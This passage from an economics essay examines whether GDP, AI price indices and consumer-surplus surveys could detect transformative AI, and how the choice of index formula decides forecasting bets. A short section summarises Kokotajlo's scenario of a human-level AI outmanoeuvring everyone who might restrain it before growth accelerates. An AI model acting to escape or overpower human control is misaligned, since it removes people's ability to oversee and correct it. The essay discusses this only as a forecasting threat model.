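The preferences in the quartet example fail this condition. A simpler utility function with a ceiling shows why. If c units of a good give utility 1 − e^(−c), no good can add more than 1 to the total. A tenth of a unit of each of two goods gives 0.19 in total, while one unit of a single good gives 0.63, so people prefer the single good. When both bundles are 100 times larger, the mixed bundle gives almost 2 and the single good almost 1, so people prefer the mixture. With homothetic preferences, multiplying both bundles by the same number never reverses a choice.

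Real preferences clearly aren't homothetic. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. The size of the resulting error matters in practice, but theory alone can't determine it. In *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Demand Instability*, Baqaee and Burstein (2021) extend the standard theory behind aggregate quantities to preferences that are non-homothetic or change over time, and find a bias in measured real consumption.

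### Exploding output with constant growth

Quartets slow GDP because their supply grows slowly. In a more extreme model by Trammell, the supply of every good explodes, yet measured growth never changes. The model has infinitely many goods, each of which becomes free on its own date. Until then, a good's price equals the number of years left. People have a fixed budget of ¼ and get utility 1 − e^(−x) from x units of a good. They therefore spend money only on goods that will become free within a year, and they buy −ln(i) units of a good that has i years left.

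| Years until free (also the price) | Units bought | Annualised growth in units | Spending relative to the average paid good | Growth × relative spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

As a good approaches the date when it becomes free, its output grows ever faster, but people spend ever less on it. The two effects cancel exactly, so real GDP grows at a constant 400% a year. The exact rate isn't important, because it depends on the unit of time. If each good took a century rather than a year to go from its first sale to being free, growth would be 4% a year, which would look ordinary.

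Trammell uses books as a real-world comparison. Anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales* for free in as many browser windows as they like, so the supply of that book has in effect exploded. This hasn't made GDP explode, because readers spend their money on new books.

In this model, each free good gives one unit of utility and one more good becomes free every year, so total utility rises steadily, by one unit a year. GDP misses the explosion in the output of each good, but it is less clear that it misses a sudden improvement in people's lives.

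*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) similarly shows that adding a constant number of new goods each year can produce steady measured growth without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of what people consume. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety*, makes much the same calculation and rightly adds that only data could show how much of the past century's growth came about this way.

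### Failures that better statistics could repair

Most familiar complaints about GDP have nothing to do with non-homothetic preferences. Trammell calls them "mere measurement issues", because with enough data statisticians could fix them all:

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Statisticians observe prices and quantities only every month, quarter or year | Collect data more often, or estimate demand between observations |
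| A new good arrives free, or so cheap that many people use it at once | Find out what the first units were worth to users |
| People cook or care for relatives at home | Estimate the value of home production and add it |
| A buyer has the power to push prices below what the good is worth to them | Weight quantities by marginal value instead of price |
| Weather, health or leisure improves without a sale | Ask what people would pay for the improvement |

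The free AI tutor belongs in this table because a survey could in principle measure the benefit that GDP leaves out. GDP-B, a proposed extension of GDP, uses such surveys.

None of these corrections would fix the quartet example. Everyone in it pays for the music, and statisticians could record every price and quantity at every moment without error. Quartets also start out in negligible quantities, so no large benefit goes unrecorded when they are introduced. GDP still ends up lower in the better world. Productivity statistics would have the same flaw, as would any welfare index that starts from real consumption, which is why Trammell and Jones propose a measure based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

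The terms of a bet can specify a better price index or add the value of free services, but they can't remove the deeper problem as long as real GDP decides the outcome.

### Events that come before growth

Kokotajlo's objection to GDP would hold even if GDP measured the economy perfectly. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the "point of no return" that worries him, but the two might require different AI capabilities and occur at different delays after those capabilities arrive. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why.

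AI might change the balance of power before it speeds up economic growth. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to do a large share of human jobs more cheaply than people do, and firms would then need years to design products and build factories. A system that cost $1 million a day to run would be far too expensive to replace most workers, but it might still be worth the money to a political faction that wanted a brilliant strategist. Wars can also be quicker than industrial change. Cortés, for example, took two years to conquer Mexico. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so the balance of power could change while growth stayed normal.

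In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, world growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%, and by then the point of no return has already passed. A question with a 30% threshold would resolve yes too late to serve as a warning. In another, a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought outmanoeuvres everyone who might restrain it. Because the AI is so expensive, output still doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so Christiano's criterion classifies the takeoff as slow.

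Kokotajlo argues that AI could become capable of causing a point of no return before it noticeably raises growth, which he guesses might require automating something like 30% of human tasks. One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should appear first. Kokotajlo accepts that this might happen.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, Trammell's co-author, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) that growth will accelerate only after AI can do nearly all the tasks that production depends on, but that disrupting a single critical task can do great harm. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system long before AI had sped up the economy.

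This argument is a poor reason to switch from GDP to another economic quantity. Employment and consumer surplus also depend on people adopting AI, so they would probably lag too. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a better proxy than world output. Someone mainly concerned about loss of control should probably ask about that directly.

### Why GDP has worked so far

For most purposes, GDP has been a good guide to living standards. Trammell accepts that someone about to land in a random country should nearly always hope for one with a high GDP, and that the same is true for someone landing in a random year within a decade or in a random century. Over short periods GDP mostly follows booms and recessions, and over long periods people have gained more of almost everything.

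But these comparisons are all within one history, whereas a forecaster has to compare possible futures. Suppose inventors can add goods only in a fixed order, and the output of each good grows more slowly than that of the one before: food at 5% a year, quartets at 2.5%, haircuts at 1.7% and so on. In the long run, an economy that stops after n goods grows by 5/n per cent a year. Each invention makes people better off but lowers growth, so ranking the possible futures by GDP growth puts them in exactly the wrong order. Within any one of these futures, higher GDP still goes with being better off, since richer countries can afford more of every good, recessions hurt, and later centuries are better than earlier ones.

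It isn't obvious that later goods improve more slowly. Semiconductors are a recent invention, and they have improved much faster than musical performances. Trammell offers two reasons why later goods might improve more slowly. A wider range of goods spreads researchers more thinly, and if producers learn by producing, new goods improve slowly while production is small. Both are plausible, but neither shows how large the effect would be after AI. If new goods improved faster than old ones, the shift in spending toward them would raise GDP growth instead.

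The best argument that GDP would register full automation concerns machines that build copies of themselves. Suppose K robots can produce everything, including robots. Each makes enough output in a year to build A new robots, and society invests a fraction s of output in doing so. The number of robots then grows at the rate

sAK ÷ K = sA

and so does output. If A = 1 and s = 30%, the economy grows by 30% a year with no further progress in technology. Better robots would raise A, perhaps enormously. Trammell notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why machines couldn't eventually do better.

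He also considers machines that do everything people would have done, but a hundred times faster, which would fit a thousand years of economic history into ten. It might be impossible to speed up some research that much. The machines might also change the direction of progress by inventing many new goods, which could slow GDP growth while making people richer. Trammell still finds both arguments powerful, and they are the main reason not to dismiss GDP as a test for transformative AI. He also suggests that GDP growth may be a fair proxy for how fast the world feels like it's changing, provided that people's spending roughly follows their attention.

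### Slow growth that is real

GDP might also grow slowly because AI has left some essential work undone. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks, each of which is a potential "weak link". With Yᵢ for the output of task i, total output is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, not a spending share as before. If ten tasks each have an output of 1 and σ = ½, unlimited output from five of them only doubles the total, and unlimited output from nine raises it tenfold. Total output stays limited unless machines can also do the tenth task.

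Jones and Tonetti estimate, using growth accounting, that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. They also estimate that 87% of productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950. But they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that the numbers may change.

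Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on which historical pattern AI follows. If AI continues the general pattern of US business, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. In a January 2026 version, they also modelled a future in which people always do a small set of tasks. Long-run growth then falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks.

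In these models, GDP is low because people have less than the best machines could make possible, whereas in the quartet example GDP understates what people have. The two cases would look much the same in the national accounts, because in both, spending shifts towards whatever grows slowly. Jones and Tonetti can't use their main model to measure how much each matters, since its list of tasks is fixed. They tried adding new goods and got many of the same predictions, but left the idea for later research.

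Others expect weak links to matter much less. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, and predicts that earlier automation will raise growth to at least 30% by then. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports simulations from Epoch AI's GATE model in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50–70% of tasks. With extra obstacles, including workers who can't switch tasks, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks.

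GATE's default settings also gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. The model provides better evidence that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth than it does about when that growth might start.

### Trammell's odds

Trammell puts the chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP, before growth has risen more than tenfold, at around one in three. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths and the human touch. In the other two-thirds of cases, machines can do everything, or enough to replace whatever they can't do. His central guess there is that growth peaks at a million to ten million times today's rate. But he is very unsure, and gives a one-in-four chance that even then growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate. The total chance of a peak that low is therefore

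⅓ + (¼ × ⅔) = ½

Ten times today's growth rate is about 30% a year, the threshold in Barnett's bets. Trammell's roughly even odds don't apply to those bets, because the bets end in 2043 and his odds have no deadline. He also thinks slow adoption and regulation could hold growth back for two or three decades.

His numbers do give a rough idea of how often GDP might mislead. The chance of full automation without explosive growth is a quarter of two-thirds, or about 17%, and some of the one-in-three chance of a bottleneck should be added to that. If people had nearly everything in abundance and spent most of their money on access to beaches, GDP would grow slowly. Trammell points out that banning beach rentals would make GDP grow explosively again, even though it would leave people worse off.

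## Price indices that adjust for quality

A bad deflator could make GDP misleading long before access to beaches is the only thing left for people to buy. In the example of AI services that became 95% cheaper, a price index that showed a 90% fall changed the winner of MacAskill's bet. Statisticians try to avoid such errors by tracking quality-adjusted prices, which measure the price of a fixed level of performance, so a better product at the same price counts as cheaper. US agencies have calculated such prices for computers since the 1980s. Economists have recently done the same for AI models, and their figures differ greatly from the official ones for software.

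### Following the same product

The simplest method is a matched-model index. A statistician lists the products on sale in both of two consecutive months, divides each product's new price by its old one, averages the ratios and multiplies the earlier month's index by that average. A product on sale in only one of the two months is excluded.

A price index can adjust for quality without anyone measuring quality, by tracking the price of each model over time. If a better laptop comes out and shops have to discount last year's model, the discount lowers the index. The method fails when sellers never change a product's price and put all the improvement into the next version.

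AI companies price much like that. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models and pay per token, a fragment of a word. Most closed models, which only their creators and licensed partners can run, kept their launch price throughout, and new versions often arrived at about the same price as the old ones. In a typical week, 1.8% of closed models changed price, compared with 5.5% of open ones, which anyone can download. An invented example shows what this does to the index:

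| Model | Benchmark score | Price in January | Price in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $10 | $10 |
| B | 60 | Not on sale | $10 |
| C | 40 | Not on sale | $1 |

Only model A was on sale in both months, and its price didn't change, so a matched-model index stays flat. Yet a developer who needs a score of 40 can now pay 90% less.

### Pricing the characteristics

A hedonic index is an attempt to solve this by estimating what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. Strassner and Wasshausen (2021), in *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services*, describe how BEA did this for photocopiers. It took the machines sold in two years and fitted a regression of the form

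ln pᵢ = α + β ln(speedᵢ) + Σ γₖxᵢₖ + δDᵢ + εᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of photocopier i, each xᵢₖ is 1 if the machine has a certain feature (such as colour) and 0 if it doesn't, and Dᵢ is 1 if the sale took place in the second year. The last term, εᵢ, is the error. The regression controls for quality through speed and features, so δ is the change in the log price of a machine of constant quality. If δ = −0.2, the quality-adjusted price fell by 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

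The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses regressions differently in the consumer price index. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, the agency estimates the value of each characteristic about every two years and applies the estimates when it has to replace a product that has disappeared from its sample. Suppose a $30 long-sleeved shirt in pure cotton replaces a $20 short-sleeved one in a cotton blend. If the coefficients are 0.15 for long sleeves and 0.25 for pure cotton, the new shirt would have cost $20 × e^(0.15 + 0.25) = $29.84 in the earlier period. BLS therefore records a rise of 16 cents rather than $10.

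Quality adjustment can turn a price increase into a decrease. In another BLS example, a 42-inch plasma television priced at $1,250 replaces a 27-inch tube set priced at $250. The raw price is 400% higher, but the regression implies that the plasma set would have cost $1,345 in the earlier period, so BLS records a fall of 7.1%.

Hedonic adjustment doesn't always make measured prices fall faster. When BLS reviewed its television index, it found that the adjustments had made little difference, sometimes raising the index and sometimes lowering it. A strict matched-model index would have fallen about 1.4 points a year faster than the published one.

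### Computers and software in US statistics

BEA introduced quality-adjusted computer prices in December 1985, after developing them with IBM. It regressed the prices of five types of equipment on characteristics such as speed and memory, and used the coefficients to estimate prices for models that weren't on sale in the base year. BLS began publishing quality-adjusted producer prices for computers in 1991, and these gradually replaced BEA's.

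Even within BLS, the method for adjusting computer prices has varied by programme. For producer prices, staff re-estimated their regressions every three or six months because computers changed too fast for a matched model, according to BLS's *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*. For consumer prices, BLS had switched by 2003 to adjusting for the cost of components, using a list of 250 to 300 values that it updated every month.

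Software prices are harder to adjust for quality, because a custom program has only one buyer and a program that a firm writes for itself has no price. Until 2003, BEA deflated both kinds with an index of programmers' pay and other costs, which in effect assumed that programmers never became more productive. It then gave the price of packaged software a 25% weight in the index. In 2018 it added an explicit productivity adjustment, which averaged only 0.8 percentage points a year from 2007 onwards.

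BEA tried to improve on its cost-based price index for software. It obtained a database of more than 8,000 software projects, which recorded how much each program could do, and tested dozens of regression models. Preliminary indices fell by 10–25% a year, while the published index rose by about 1%. But the results were so unstable that BEA didn't trust any of them and kept the cost-based method.

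The official figures therefore show very little progress. In BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), the index for custom software fell from 109.5 in 1985 to 100 in 2017, or less than 0.3% a year. In BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2025), the index for all software investment fell from 218.8 at the start of 1959 to 100 in 2017, or about 1.3% a year. If AI let programmers write the same program in a fifth of the time, an adjustment of 0.8 points a year would miss most of the gain.

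### The earlier debate about mismeasurement

When productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, just as smartphones and free online services were spreading, some economists suspected that the slowdown was only a measurement error. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 1999 Jerry Hausman showed that the consumer price index for telecommunications had risen about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because BLS was slow to include mobile phones. In 2018 David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found that official price indices had substantially understated how fast computer chip prices were falling.

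Even a large error of this kind in one product's price index can have little effect on measured inflation for the whole economy. If a category makes up 2% of spending, an error of 2.3 percentage points in its price index changes overall inflation by less than 0.05 points. Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf concluded in 2016, and Chad Syverson in 2017, that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Mismeasurement also didn't fit the pattern across countries, because the slowdown wasn't systematically worse where one would expect more digital output to go unmeasured.

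Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion and don't think mismeasurement of AI has changed headline GDP much so far. But they expect AI to be different from chips and the internet, whose benefits were limited by how much people could do with them. AI could remove that limit by replacing the people. The argument is reasonable, though there is little sign of this effect yet. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effects on aggregate productivity still appear small.

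### How Korinek and McKelvey measure AI output

Official statistics don't report AI separately, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate its output from the electricity that US data centres use. They divide the electricity by the power each type of chip draws to get hours of computing, then multiply those hours by the chip's hourly rent. By this measure, US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, a growth rate of roughly 144% a year.

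They assume that half of the computing goes to training and research and half to inference, or running finished models to produce answers. Very little data exists on the true split. To find out how many answers a dollar buys, they use data from Demirer and colleagues, who sort models into tiers by their average score on eight benchmarks, compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The data give each tier's lowest price per million tokens each week.

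This avoids the problem with models A, B and C because it tracks the price of achieving a given score rather than the price of a particular product. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years (GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model of 2023). Korinek and McKelvey put the average fall across the tiers at about 97% a year, which means a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of a given standard as it did a year earlier.

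Newer models also write longer answers, and buyers pay for every token. The length of responses to benchmark questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16, so the effective price of an answer falls by about 94% a year. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about 65% a year. Their growth rates are:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
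|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Physical computing | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted training | 782% | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Inference and training combined | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| Real "AI GDP" | 2,600% | 2,658% |

Korinek and McKelvey explain "AI GDP" by imagining that all data centres and AI laboratories sit on an island. The island sells answers to the rest of the economy, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labour. Its GDP, the value of the answers plus the investment minus the imports, was about $251 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

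The exact percentages deserve little weight. The combined figure of 2,290%, for example, is the arithmetic mean of 3,798% and 782%, while a geometric mean of the two growth factors would give about 1,750%. A separate estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, puts spending growth at 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. But neither alternative comes close to closing the gap between growth in spending and growth in quality-adjusted output.

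### Why so little of this reaches GDP

Total US growth is still in low single digits, even if part of the economy is growing by 2,600% a year, because that sector is small and most of its output is an intermediate input, like a baker's flour.

Suppose a law firm sells $100 of advice to households and spends $10 on AI. A year later the AI is 16 times as capable per dollar, and the firm still spends $10. Measured with a quality-adjusted index, the AI company's real output has risen 16-fold, but so has the law firm's real use of AI, and the two cancel out in GDP. Real GDP rises only if the firm sells more advice, charges less for it, or gives better advice and statisticians measure the improvement.

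The price index for legal advice therefore matters more here than the one for AI. BLS last published its consumer price index for legal services for September 2024. BEA kept using unpublished values, which moved erratically, and in June 2026 announced a switch to producer prices. In the same update, it planned to stop using a price index for investment advice and to estimate the quantity from the industry's employment data instead. If AI let half as many advisers give the same clients the same advice, that method could show output falling.

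Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call these figures upper bounds because nobody knows how much the better answers add to final output.

One reason to expect much less is that higher benchmark scores don't necessarily make a model more useful. Someone who asks a model to tidy up an email gains little from its skill at graduate-level physics. Buyers also seem to care about things that benchmarks don't measure. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score, yet supplied less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter for most of 2025. An index that follows the cheapest model in each tier counts the whole saving, including the part that most buyers turned down.

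The same data allow a rough hedonic estimate. During 2025, the average price that buyers paid per token stayed about the same, while the score of the median token rose from 30 to 44. In a regression across 152 models, each extra point was associated with a 3.9% higher price. The 14 extra points were therefore worth about 73% more, and getting them at no extra cost amounts to a price fall of 42%, not 97%. The 42% shouldn't be taken as the true figure either, because the score alone explains only a tenth of the variation in prices, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, with programming making up nearly half of recent use. Both estimates are defensible, yet they imply that a dollar buys anywhere from less than twice as much as a year earlier to 35 times as much.

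### When the formula decides the bet

Even if everyone agreed on the price of AI, real GDP would still depend on the index formula. Suppose AI makes up 2% of final spending. Its quality-adjusted price falls by 94% in a year, and spending on it doesn't change, so people get 1 ÷ 0.06 = 16.67 times as much. The output of everything else grows by 2% at constant prices. If total spending starts at 100, the indices are:

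Laspeyres = 0.02 × 16.67 + 0.98 × 1.02 = 1.333

Paasche = 101.96 ÷ (98 + 0.12) = 1.039

Fisher = √(1.333 × 1.039) = 1.177

A Törnqvist index is another standard formula. It is a geometric average of the growth in each quantity, weighted by the average of the old and new spending shares:

Törnqvist = exp(0.0198 × ln 16.67 + 0.9802 × ln 1.02) = 1.078

Without quality adjustment, statisticians would record growth of about 2%. With it, they would record 7.8% using a Törnqvist index or 17.7% using an annual Fisher index. A bet with a 15% threshold, like MacAskill's, would therefore pay out only under the Fisher index.

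The two formulas usually agree closely, but they diverge here because the Laspeyres half of the Fisher index values all the new AI at last year's price, as if people would have paid that much for 16 times as many answers. If people always spent the same fraction of their budget on AI, the Törnqvist figure would be very close to their actual gain. A constant fraction is plausible in the short run. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a provider cuts the price of a model by 1%, its sales rise by just over 1%, which leaves spending almost unchanged. However, demand for AI as a whole may respond less to price than demand for one provider's version of it.

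Chaining more often narrows the gap. If the price of AI falls steadily through the year, growth comes out as follows:

| Links in the chain | Fisher | Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 17.7% | 7.8% |
| One a quarter | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| One a month | 7.9% | 7.8% |

If the price falls gradually, it falls by less in each short period, so it matters less whether the statistician uses the old price or the new one. But if a new model caused the whole 94% fall between one quarter and the next, even a quarterly Fisher index would show growth of about 18%. MacAskill would then win his bet, which he would lose if the price fell steadily, even though people would end the year with the same goods in both cases.

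Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound also depends on the index formula. By their measure, AI GDP was roughly 0.15% of US GDP in 2023, 0.35% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. If all of it counts as final output, an annual Fisher index attributes about 2 percentage points of growth to AI in 2024 and 5 in 2025, close to their figures. A Törnqvist index attributes only about 1 point in 2024 and 2 in 2025.

### What statistical offices are doing about AI

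Statistical offices follow an international standard, the System of National Accounts, and its 2025 edition is the first to classify AI as a distinct type of software. It also treats data as an asset, valued at the cost of producing it. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, see this as progress but doubt that it will make a transformation visible. A separate category helps economists find investment in AI, but they still need a way to deflate that investment and to measure what AI does in the industries that use it. Valuing data at cost is also awkward because the same training data become more valuable as models improve.

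Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. Tables of what industries bought from each other would have recorded more engines going into cotton mills and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory. They also point out that matched-model and hedonic methods work best for products such as cars, whose characteristics are visible and fairly stable. An AI service can improve from week to week while its price stays the same, and sellers may charge customers different prices.

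In their most worrying case, better technology makes measured output fall, as with the free AI tutor. This can happen even when people pay for the AI. Suppose 100 families each pay a tax adviser $200 a year, then all switch to a $10 AI service that does the job equally well. Neither price has changed. Statisticians will record a 95% fall in the quantity of tax advice if they treat the adviser and the AI as different products, but a 95% fall in price and no change in quantity if they treat them as the same service. Korinek and McKelvey similarly expect the relevant comparison to shift from one AI model against another to AI against human wages. How statisticians handle the switch from humans to AI could matter more for forecasts of transformative AI than any refinement in comparing this year's models with last year's.

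Even finding the AI sector in US data is difficult. BEA's detailed tables distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking but have a single category for engineering services, so a separate account for AI would need outside data (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2026). In June, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy during 2026 (Arora 2026). They are meant to cover activities such as building data centres and developing algorithms, which would help measure the sector's size but not necessarily its prices.

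### Settling a forecast with AI prices

The quality-adjusted price or output of AI is a poor test of transformation. On Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, a question on whether US AI output would grow by 1,000% in a year would have resolved yes in both 2024 and 2025, when the wider economy grew at an ordinary pace. A quality-adjusted price index is more useful within GDP, as a better deflator for the AI services that households buy. It would correct for falling prices, but not for services that were free from the start or for new goods like the string quartets.

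Limited range is less of a problem, because a price can keep halving forever. But once most models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer shows further improvement, and someone has to choose a harder test and decide how its scores correspond to the old ones.

Precision is much worse. In the example with AI at 2% of spending, a price fall of 42% gives total growth of 3.1% under either formula. A fall of 97%, measured per token rather than per answer, gives 9.3% with a Törnqvist index and 31.6% with an annual Fisher index. Ignoring the length of answers is therefore enough to push the Fisher figure past even Barnett's 30% threshold.

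The data may also stop being available. Demirer and colleagues assembled their prices from OpenRouter's website and the Internet Archive, with gaps until late 2024, and their tiers depend on a private company's benchmarks. BLS and BEA will probably outlast both companies, but the agencies may change their methods several times before a long bet ends.

The index is also easy to manipulate when it follows the cheapest model in each tier. A company with money on the outcome could sell one model at a loss for a few weeks, or train it on the benchmark questions to get it into a higher tier than its abilities justify. Weighting prices by sales over several months would make the discount far more expensive, since the company would have to sell at a loss to a large part of the market. Keeping the test questions secret would make the score harder to inflate.

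## Choice experiments that measure consumer surplus

Even a perfect price index would miss a service that was free from the start, but economists can value it by asking users how much money they would want in return for giving it up. The smallest sum a person would take is their willingness to accept (WTA), which equals their consumer surplus from a free service. WTA also equals the surplus from a paid service, because someone who gives up a $20 subscription saves $20 and can accept that much less. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and several co-authors have used WTA to build GDP-B, an extension of GDP (the B stands for benefits), and to estimate what generative AI is worth to Americans.

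### Paying people to leave Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered each American participant a single random sum, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. The share of people who refused each sum gives a demand curve. The researchers promised to carry out one in 200 of the choices, and they could check remotely whether the person had stayed off Facebook. Participants who overstated how much they valued Facebook therefore risked missing a payment they would rather have had.

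The median user wanted $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The confidence intervals ran from $32 to $72 and from $27 to $52, so the fall could easily be chance. *How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018), an independent study, used auctions that paid the winners to deactivate their accounts, and found that the average user wanted more than $1,000 for a year.

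Other services are harder to monitor. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2019) describes a laboratory study at a Dutch university in which researchers told 426 participants that anyone selected would have to change their password to a random code, kept in a sealed envelope for the month. The median participant wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and €0.18 for Skype. Participants said they needed WhatsApp to reach friends and classmates. They would presumably have wanted much less if everyone had switched to another app together, so multiplying €536 by the number of users would overstate what users would lose as a group.

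Hypothetical questions are far cheaper, at as little as 10 cents a response. Brynjolfsson and colleagues collected almost 65,000 answers about giving up a whole category of digital services for a year. The median compensation people wanted in 2017 ranged from $17,530 for search engines to $155 for all instant messaging, with email at $8,414. The Dutch participants wanted several times $155 to give up just one messaging app for one month. The countries, samples and stakes all differed, but the gap still makes it hard to put much faith in either number alone.

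### Adding the benefits to GDP

The working paper version of *GDP-B* adds a free good to GDP in two ways, and applies both to Facebook between 2003, just before its launch, and 2017. The journal article followed six years after the working paper (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025).

The "total income" method multiplies the median WTA by the number of users and adds the result to nominal GDP. At $506 a year for each of 202 million American users, Facebook was worth about $102 billion in 2017, when nominal GDP was $19.39 trillion. Its value in 2003 was zero. When both years' totals are deflated with the ordinary GDP deflator, including Facebook raises growth from 2003 to 2017 by 0.68 percentage points, or 0.05 points a year.

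The other method treats Facebook in 2003 as a product so expensive that nobody used it. The price that would have had this effect is its reservation price, w₀. Write w₁ for Facebook's value per user in 2017, z for the number of users, Y for nominal GDP in 2003, γ for the growth factor of consumer prices and P for the growth factor of the GDP deflator divided by γ. The addition to growth is then

(γw₀ − w₁)z ÷ [γY(1 + P)]

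and with w₀ = $2,152 it comes to

(1.3 × $2,152 − $506) × 202 million ÷ (1.3 × $11.5 trillion × 2.01) = 1.54%

or 0.11 points a year. The weak spot is w₀, a price that nobody ever charged. The researchers found it by extending their demand curve to the point where no one would keep Facebook, and they left out the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including those answers raises w₀ to $8,126 and Facebook's total contribution to welfare from $231 billion to $1,013 billion.

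Better smartphones add about 0.63 points a year, much more than Facebook, according to the abstract of the 2025 article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new measurement for the value of free goods* (2025). Both methods build on ordinary real GDP, so GDP-B can include the free AI tutor but doesn't remove the path dependence in the string quartet example.

*The Digital Welfare of Nations*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, reports the largest experiment so far, which covers 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. The researchers again made real offers, this time with a 2% chance that a choice would count. Of the 381 people selected, only 113 deactivated their accounts and collected the money. The researchers could notify people only by email, and deactivation took at least eight clicks. Later in the survey, 23,752 of the participants ranked ten digital services against each other and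 against sums of money. The researchers used the value of Facebook to convert these rankings into dollars.

The researchers estimated that the ten services were worth $2.52 trillion a year across the 13 countries, including $1.29 trillion in the United States. They excluded a third of the participants who had to rank two sums of money, because those participants did not rank them sensibly. Five of the eight authors worked at Meta during the research, and Meta, which owns Facebook, has an interest in a high figure.

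### What is generative AI worth?

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the method to AI. They surveyed American users of generative AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them to imagine giving up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month from the next morning. Each person considered one random offer of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The researchers then fitted a logit model, in which the probability of accepting an offer of p dollars is

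Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p), where Λ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the demand curve, up to the highest offer:

median = e^(−α/β)

mean = ∫₀^500 [1 − Λ(α + β ln p)] dp

Total surplus for a year is the mean times the number of users times 12.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
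| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Share of adults using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

People who used AI regularly valued it more than occasional users did, with a median about $37 a month higher. Men, older people and those who used AI at work also valued it more. Neither a college degree nor using several AI tools made a clear difference.

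The paper gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.39 in its table and $2.27 in parts of the text, so the median rose either about 3.4-fold or fivefold in eight months. The number of users is also uncertain. The 48% share comes from February 2025, but the survey took place in July, and the same source puts the share at 55% in August. Using 55% raises the 2025 total to $133 billion and cuts its growth up to March 2026 from 48% to 29%.

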